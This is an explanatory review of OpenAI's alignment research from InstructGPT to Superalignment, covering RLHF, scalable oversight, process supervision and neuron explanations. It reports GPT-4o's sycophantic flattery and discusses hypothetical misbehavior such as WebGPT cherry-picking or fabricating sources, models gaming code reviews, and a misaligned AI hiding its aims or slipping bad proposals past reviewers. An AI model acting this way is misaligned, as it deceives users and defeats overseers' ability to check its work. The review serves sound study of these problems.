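# OpenAI's alignment publications from InstructGPT to Superalignment, 2021 to 2023

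## What problem was OpenAI trying to solve, and what did InstructGPT achieve?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published nine posts between September 2021 and December 2023 on alignment, which means making an AI system act as the people it serves intend. Most came with a research paper. The everyday problem was that OpenAI's language models often failed to do what customers asked. Most of the posts address a harder problem, which is how to get the right behavior from AI whose work people cannot easily check, including future AI much smarter than humans.

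- 23 September 2021: a model that summarizes whole books, trained with human feedback.
- December 2021: WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web and citing pages.
- 27 January 2022: InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.
- 13 June 2022: AI-written critiques that help people find flaws in a text.
- 24 August 2022: OpenAI's overall plan for alignment research.
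- 9 May 2023: GPT-4 writing explanations of single neurons in a smaller language model.
- 31 May 2023: process supervision, or feedback on each step of a mathematical solution.
- 5 July 2023: the launch of Superalignment, a team for aligning AI much smarter than people.
- 14 December 2023: experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one.

With InstructGPT, OpenAI brought its alignment research into a product for the first time. Much of the later work tried to fix the weak point in InstructGPT's training method.

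### Predicting text and following instructions

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, where a request is often followed by something other than an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, attributes much of GPT-3's bad behavior to this mismatch between predicting text and answering requests. In the post's example, both models were asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind (explain gravity, explain relativity, explain the big bang), while InstructGPT began telling the story. GPT-3 already had much of the ability it needed, and customers could often draw it out with a carefully written prompt.

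The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), defined an aligned model as one that acts on a user's explicit intentions, such as doing the task, and implicit ones, such as not making things up or causing harm. It summed this up as being helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers could not measure honesty directly because they would have had to compare a model's statements with its beliefs, and they had no way to determine those beliefs. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements were correct.

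### The three steps

The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward model, which is fitted to human judgements. Researchers had first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's API, their interface to GPT-3. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the judgements.

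In the first step, these labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The labelers also wrote about 11,300 of the prompts, because OpenAI needed plain instructions to start with and customers rarely sent them to GPT-3.

The second step produced the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, so the number of comparisons was far larger than the number of prompts. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model altered to give a single number in place of text, and training pushed it to score the preferred output of each pair above the other. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

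`loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)`

where each r is a score and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the preferred output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the labeler chosen the other output, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction to the model much larger. Only differences matter here. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by making the labelers' own demonstrations score zero on average.

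In the third step the model practiced on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels at all. It wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring answers more likely. That makes the step cheap, but it also carries a risk, because the score is only a stand-in for human judgement and a model that pushes hard enough on a stand-in can find answers that score well and read badly. The training objective therefore has more in it than the reward:

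`maximize E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_new(z) ]`

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, z is a passage of GPT-3's original training text, and π is the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text. E is an average over many examples. The term with β penalizes drifting away from the model that the first step produced. Ouyang and colleagues set β to only 0.02, but the penalty adds up over a long answer. If an answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each has become twice as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of the ratio is about 69 and the penalty is about 1.39. The answer has to gain that much reward to offset the penalty, and the reward model would assign the same gap to two answers if one were preferred 80% of the time.

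### The alignment tax

The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. OpenAI added it because training on customers' prompts alone made the model worse at several standard language tests. OpenAI called this an alignment tax, meaning the capability a model loses when it is made better aligned. (If capability rises, the tax is negative.) Ouyang and colleagues cared about the tax because people have a motive to use unaligned models if aligned ones do worse at tasks they value.

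Their fix was to alternate. Each update toward higher reward came with an update on GPT-3's original data, so that abilities which customers' prompts seldom exercised stayed in training. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without original data | RLHF with original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
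| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF with the original training data mixed in scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered most, but not all, of the loss on translation. Mixing in this data could help much less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, RLHF alone scored 13.1, and RLHF with the original data scored only 15.2. A model trained on the demonstrations alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the decline on this benchmark.

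Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger drift penalty on their smallest model, which would have been a simpler solution. Even raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not restore the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply.

### What improved and what did not

Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. In the most quoted result, labelers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

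The test prompts in this comparison came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which could have favored it, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results barely changed. They also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to those models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Academic collections of that period leaned toward tasks with answers a computer could mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, against 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

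Training InstructGPT took far less computation than training GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). For the largest InstructGPT model, the supervised training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. OpenAI reasonably concluded that so little training could not have taught the model much that was new, and described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

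The evidence that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 is mixed. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their results section, which relies on human ratings, they called the gains small but significant and reported that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. An automatic scorer showed a rise from 25% to 69% for the largest models, but the acknowledgements thank two outside researchers for pointing out that this scorer overstated the gains, so the human ratings look safer to rely on. The evidence that InstructGPT made up fewer facts is stronger. In tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time,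 compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instructions it was given. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. One would expect this from a model that had become better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they usually complied even when doing so could cause harm.

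InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 in social bias. On two sets of paired sentences that differ only in a detail such as the gender of a pronoun, InstructGPT favored one sentence in each pair about as strongly as GPT-3 did, and more strongly when told to be respectful. Both models rarely produced sexual or violent content, and their rates did not differ significantly.

Another observation that mattered for the later research was that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about a program, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it concerned code. Ouyang and colleagues, who gave examples but no measurements, took this as a sign that a model might carry instruction-following over to tasks where nobody had supervised it.

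### Whose preferences?

A reward model learns the preferences of whoever does the ranking. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the rankings by writing the labelers' instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had picked those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged these influences. They claimed to have aligned a model to one particular group for one particular use, and did not claim that it was the right group.

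Even within the group, two labelers agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had just one labeler judge most comparisons. OpenAI also changed the labelers' instructions, from putting helpfulness first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model had merely learned its labelers' quirks. In the first, they hired people who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test for the job. These people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. In the second, they divided the original labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and checked its predictions on the fifth. The reward model predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for labelers whose rankings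 it was trained on. The higher figure is about how often two labelers agree with each other.

So the model had not just memorized the preferences of 40 labelers. But the new labelers came from the same two vendors, and the five groups had all worked under OpenAI's guidance. Neither test included the users who wrote the prompts or the people whom the outputs might affect. An average rate of agreement also doesn't show what a model should do when people disagree, for instance when a text concerns a minority whose members see it differently from everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving such a group's preferences more weight, or training models that could adapt to different groups, but left both for future work.

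### When people reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's August 2022 plan identified a deeper limit of RLHF, which is that it relies on people being able to judge the output. When they cannot, training rewards whatever looks good to them, and a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

InstructGPT already had a harmless case of this. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it didn't say that the pumpkin would explode. It answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, but labelers may have rewarded hedging in general, which the reward model then learned to favor.

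A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its account does not isolate the effect of the buttons because the update combined several changes.

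The checks before release had much the same blind spot. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

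Those answers weren't too technical for users to judge, and many users liked them, so the trouble with human feedback starts well before AI surpasses human expertise. OpenAI now addresses this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2026 version, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models should look past literal instructions and immediate approval to what people intend, without privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

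## How can people judge AI output that is hard for them to check?

The human judgements behind RLHF get slower and more expensive to collect as tasks get harder, and eventually people can't make them at all. Scalable oversight is the field's term for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided, often with help from other AI. Jan Leike, who helped manage OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will miss many of the subtle bugs, but they can check a specific spot much more easily when a second model points to a possible bug there.

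In 2018 Leike and others had proposed repeating this method, under the name recursive reward modeling. People first train a model on tasks they can judge. That model helps them judge a harder task, and they use those judgements to train a second model, which helps them with a still harder one. This works only if the help is easier to check than the original work, because otherwise people are trusting an assistant they cannot assess.

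### Splitting a book into pieces

A person needs many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided most of that reading by training GPT-3 to summarize a book in stages. Suppose a book has 100,000 words, a program cuts it into passages of 500 words, and each stage shrinks the text to a tenth:

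| Stage | Words going in | Summaries written | Words coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

To compare two second-stage summaries, a rater reads ten short summaries, about 500 words in all, instead of the 5,000 words of the book that they summarize. Even at the last stage, the rater reads only 1,000 words. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

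"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" also found that people didn't have to judge every part of a book. A model trained only on the opening section (typically 10 to 13 passages, plus the summary that combined them) summarized whole books about as well as one trained on all parts of the book and all stages of summarizing.

Real books shrink less evenly. *Romeo and Juliet* went from 25,433 words to 5,809, then to 692, and finally to 116, according to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*.

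For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, write a summary and rate the model's summaries. The model had not seen any of these books. The best model's summaries got 6 out of 7 about 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time. A 6 is close to the average for a human-written summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Most of the model's summaries were well below that level, and many read like a list of events.

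Some of the errors came from the splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The final summary of *Romeo and Juliet* says Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he means to kill himself. Raters at the higher stages were unlikely to catch such mistakes, because they judged each summary only against the text that the model was summarizing. If a first-stage summary contained a falsehood, a second-stage summary that repeated it would look accurate to them.

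Wu and colleagues also worried about information that only matters in combination, such as small signs of growing resentment, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. They suggested that a model could learn how to divide up the task. If an unfamiliar character appeared in chapter two, the model could then generate a question about who it was, and a copy given chapter one could generate the answer. One of the researchers later thought the team should probably have started with richer decompositions like this.

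### Making the model show its evidence

A short answer to a factual question can take hours of research to check. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues required their model to support its answers with quotations from web pages. A labeler could then check whether the quoted sources supported a claim, which is easier than independently checking whether the claim is true.

Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser for GPT-3. At each step, the model received the question, a portion of the current page, its recent actions and the passages it had quoted. It replied with a single command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Once it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the quotations.

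The model first learned to use the browser by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and most of these comparisons were used to train a reward model.

The best version of WebGPT used rejection sampling, which requires no further training. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Labelers preferred these answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, they preferred its answers 58% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and choose an answer after seeing what each attempt produced.

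Labelers preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally get a model past 50%, so training on human comparisons probably improved it further. New contractors, who saw the answers without citations, preferred WebGPT's to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues still trusted this test less than the first because many Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort replies.

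WebGPT did worse on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, counting answers like "I have no comment", but only 54% were both true and informative. It did better than GPT-3 and worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT replied that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought. It sometimes quoted unreliable sources when answering such questions, and citations make an answer look more authoritative even if the sources are unreliable.

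Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method rewarded WebGPT for citing whatever labelers found convincing, even if it misrepresented the evidence as a whole. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions built into a question, and OpenAI expected more capable models to cherry-pick their sources. OpenAI hoped to counter this with debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

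The second warning was about giving a model live web access during training. WebGPT could only search and follow links. If it had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and reinforcement learning would have rewarded it for doing so. Nakano and colleagues thought the risk from WebGPT was very low, but they wanted developers of more capable models to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even in training. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier models access the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

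### Asking a model to find the flaws

Citations help a rater check what an answer contains, but not what it leaves out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to critique summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting was really a video game.

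To test whether model-written critiques help people find flaws, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list as many flaws as they could find in a summary. One group saw eight critiques written by the model and could adopt or edit them. A control group saw no critiques. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, sometimes planting a flaw that was hard to spot.

The assisted group found about 50% more flaws than the control group. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the control group, and rated the summaries lower.

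Evaluators may have made more criticisms with the model's help simply because they accepted bad critiques. The planted flaws made it possible to check this, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them. Evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, which means they still missed more than half. The writers also judged whether the other criticisms of their summaries were valid, and about the same proportion passed with help (71%) as without (73%). The extra criticisms were therefore mostly valid, although the largest increase was in minor flaws and many concerned omissions.

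The study also found a gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to predict whether a summary was flawed and to write critiques. It was better at predicting flaws than at critiquing them, which suggests that it detected some problems it could not or did not describe. They found no sign that the gap was closing in larger models. The gap would matter a great deal if a model were trying to mislead its supervisors, because people have little to check if they are told only that an answer is wrong, and not what is wrong with it.

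Larger models became better at criticizing their own work, even though their summaries were harder to fault. Saunders and colleagues had trained the models by imitation, however, and did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning. The task was also not very hard. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledged that people needed about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so the experiment showed AI helping people with something they could already do.

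### From critiques to code review

OpenAI moved to a harder task with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticized code written by ChatGPT. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how trainers inserted bugs into the code and wrote feedback as if they had just discovered them. The trainers then compared several critiques of the altered code and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug.

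Trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. When people wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help, a second trainer preferred them to critiques people wrote alone more than 60% of the time. People working with CriticGPT also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. But CriticGPT's false alarms sometimes caused trainers to make labeling mistakes, and it was designed for errors that a reviewer can point to in one place. OpenAI conceded that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate.

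OpenAI has since made AI review part of its ordinary engineering. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) treats it as one of several checks on code that AI now produces faster than people can thoroughly inspect. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the company's model reviewed every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did much better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines.

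Those reactions are weak evidence of safety because developers can't react to a serious bug that both they and the reviewer missed. The same Codex model both writes and reviews code, so it could well have the same blind spots in both roles. Trębacz also warned that developers might rely on the reviews too much and that models might learn to game them.

Recursive reward modeling would need such help to keep working as models get stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed in a chain where each AI oversees a somewhat stronger one. It measures strength in Elo points, as in chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the system at the end of the chain was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and less often for still stronger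 systems. These results come from calculations rather than trials of a real oversight system, but they give little reason to hope that adding more overseers will be enough.

### Grading each step of the reasoning

Checking the reasoning one step at a time can also make a long answer easier to judge. Process supervision gives feedback on every step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer and so can reward a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using reward models based on GPT-4. OpenAI had announced the results in May 2023.

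Labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, since these showed where that model made mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

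The process-supervised reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these together:

`score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ`

A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60. If the probability of one step drops to 0.10, the score falls to about 0.06, so a single bad step is enough to give an otherwise convincing solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by best-of-N selection, the same idea as WebGPT's rejection sampling. One model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, each reward model chose the one it scored highest, and a computer checked the final answer. They also tried a majority vote, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model. A second test used 100 solutions per question on recent science and mathematics exams that could not have been in the models' original training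 data.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome supervision | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have skewed the comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using labels from the large process-supervised model instead of from people. The smaller models trained with process supervision also performed better than those trained with outcome supervision.

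OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) said that the method had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, because the safer method also performed better. But the experiment measured only performance, as the proportion of correct final answers. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit the scoring. They did not test this. The model that wrote the solutions never trained against either reward model, so it could not have learned to exploit one.

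In OpenAI's defense, an alignment tax is a loss of capability, so if process supervision is safer, a capability test is the right way to look for a tax. Reaching a correct answer through false reasoning is also a small alignment failure, and Lightman and colleagues cited earlier work in which process supervision had reduced it. The result is good evidence that process supervision need not reduce capability in mathematics, but it does not show whether the method makes a model safer. Later OpenAI research advised caution about training directly on a model's reasoning.

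Mathematics is also unusually easy to check this way. If every step of a solution is valid, the whole solution is valid, whereas a series of accurate chapter summaries can still miss the point of a novel. The labelers could follow the steps, and they had the correct final answers. On problems where people can't judge the individual steps, they would need help from AI to provide process supervision.

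## How did OpenAI plan to align AI smarter than people, and what became of the plan?

Book summaries, cited answers and critiques each helped people supervise a particular kind of task. In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu explained where OpenAI hoped this work would lead. Their post, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), was a plan for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Its central idea was to build AI aligned well enough to help people solve the rest of the alignment problem.

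### The 2022 plan

The plan had three parts: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and it expected one to be very hard to find. So it proposed to have AI gradually take over the search, while people spent more of their time reviewing the research. Each generation of AI would help align the next. OpenAI thought that building AI good enough to start this process would probably not require any fundamentally new ideas.

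The plan depended heavily on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. Leike had argued for this five months earlier. He said that the field was short of researchers, and that a model could turn computing power into research by proposing a hundred ideas, or a million, from which people would pick the best.

Reviewers would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose one idea in a thousand is sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ideas and only 1% of the unsound ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, they would approve 90 sound ones and 999 unsound ones, so only about 8% of the approved ideas would be sound. And if they picked the most convincing idea out of a million, they might well pick the one that best exploited their mistakes, which is the same weakness RLHF has.

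Leike answered that if people can't recognize a good proposal even with AI help, they will have the same trouble with proposals from human researchers. That seems right for honest mistakes, but a misaligned AI might try to get a bad proposal past its reviewers, which human researchers usually don't. Conceptual work is also harder to judge than claims about a model's behavior, which people can test by experiment. Leike conceded that alignment researchers largely disagreed about which conceptual work counted as progress.

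OpenAI also claimed that it needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that these should be easier to align than general-purpose systems or ones much smarter than people. Language models looked promising because they had learned a lot about human values from the internet and did not pursue goals of their own by default. They could also do much of the research by writing text or code, without unrestricted internet access. This argument has weakened in one respect, because the models that became capable of research are also agents. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described models that operate computers, collaborate with each other and carry out research projects.

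The post ended with a list of limitations. OpenAI had underinvested in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and in robustness, which means behaving well under unusual or hostile conditions. AI assistants that helped with evaluation could amplify their own subtle biases. Lessons from models like InstructGPT might not apply if AI changed abruptly, and the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal.

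The whole plan could fail because the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it wasn't properly aligned. The plan needed AI to become useful for this research before it became dangerous. Otherwise, people would have to trust the AI before it had helped them find out whether they could. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility but did not explain how it would tell which would come first.

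### Objections from outside OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both well-known pessimists about alignment, praised OpenAI for publishing a plan but rejected the plan. Their colleague Rob Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, described it as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Yudkowsky and Soares still thought a public plan was valuable because it forces an organization to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where other people can find the inconsistencies. They urged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. They withheld their detailed objections for the time being and asked readers to write their own first.

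In a long reply, one reader wrote that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach assumed either that the plan was very unlikely to fail or that failure would come with a clear warning. The reader said it also assumed that OpenAI could hold off on its next model until it had aligned the current one, or that the current one would be safe in the meantime. The reader asked what procedures OpenAI had for holding off, and saw no evidence of any.

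Leike thanked the critics and linked to a longer defense, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), adding that he didn't expect it to persuade most of them. He now leads an alignment team at Anthropic and still favors learning by iteration. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Progress has so far been gradual enough to make this a serious reply. But iteration works only as long as people can see the failures and survive them, and a model that hid its aims until it could act on them would give no warning.

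Another objection was that an AI able to do alignment research would speed up AI development at least as much as it sped up alignment. The same commenter saw three ways for OpenAI to avoid this problem: the assistants might be useful only for alignment, OpenAI might restrict them to that use, or there might be enough time for alignment anyway. The commenter believed none of these was true.

Leike had discussed this risk before the plan came out. He observed that experimental alignment research is mostly like other machine-learning research day to day, so an AI that could do one could probably do the other. He expected AI to automate machine-learning research anyway once models were capable enough, so he concluded that building an alignment assistant might not change the overall pace. If he was right, the assistant would not make the race worse, but he gave no reason in his reply to think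 that alignment would win it.

### AI explanations of neurons

OpenAI published its first work under the automated-research pillar in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. A neuron is a unit in the network that produces a number, its activation, for each token of text. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by reading examples, which is hard for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

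The method has three steps. Take a neuron that seems to respond to certain years:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

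Suppose the text is "She moved in 2002." and the real activations on its five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97.

OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. It reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and humans still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, which suggested that the method would improve as AI did. But it worked worse on larger models, so the explainers would have to improve faster than models became harder to explain.

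Even the high scores were unreliable. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. When an explanation implied that a neuron would activate, the neuron did so 64% of the time. The explanations covered only half of the cases in which the neurons activated. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

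The reason is that OpenAI calculated each score from ten passages, five in which the neuron had activated most strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4's explanation covers both "2000" and "2001", half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the score will reflect this only if "2001" appears in the sample. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

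Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what the explanations implied. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into the model as it reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. In tasks of this type, involving numbers, verbs, places and other things, they found no evidence that the neurons had the expected effect, even when they changed groups of neurons with similar explanations. They could not rule out an effect in other tasks. Still, a safety inspector who relied on these explanations could easily examine the wrong part of the model.

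They suspected that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain, because a model may spread one concept over many neurons. By 2025 much of the field had moved on to studying these distributed patterns, usually called features, and often still used language models to label them. This solves part of the problem, but a label for a feature, like one for a neuron, can fit the examples a researcher checks and fail on others. In September 2026 Pachocki still wrote of an "intellect we don't fully understand".

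### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI made the third pillar the main goal of a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a cofounder. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an automated alignment researcher, an AI that does alignment research at a roughly human level, and then running it with vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

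To align this first automated researcher, the team would develop a training method, validate the resulting model and then stress-test the process. The training would combine AI-assisted evaluation with research on how models generalize from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they can't. For validation, the team would automate the search for bad behavior and, with work like the neuron explanations, for signs of problems inside the model. For the stress test, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods detected the worst of them. This is a sensible check, but a model made misaligned on purpose may be easier to detect than one that became misaligned by accident.

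Much had changed in less than a year:

| | August 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AGI | Superintelligence |
| Existing methods | Probably enough to build AI that helps with alignment research | Will not scale to superintelligence |
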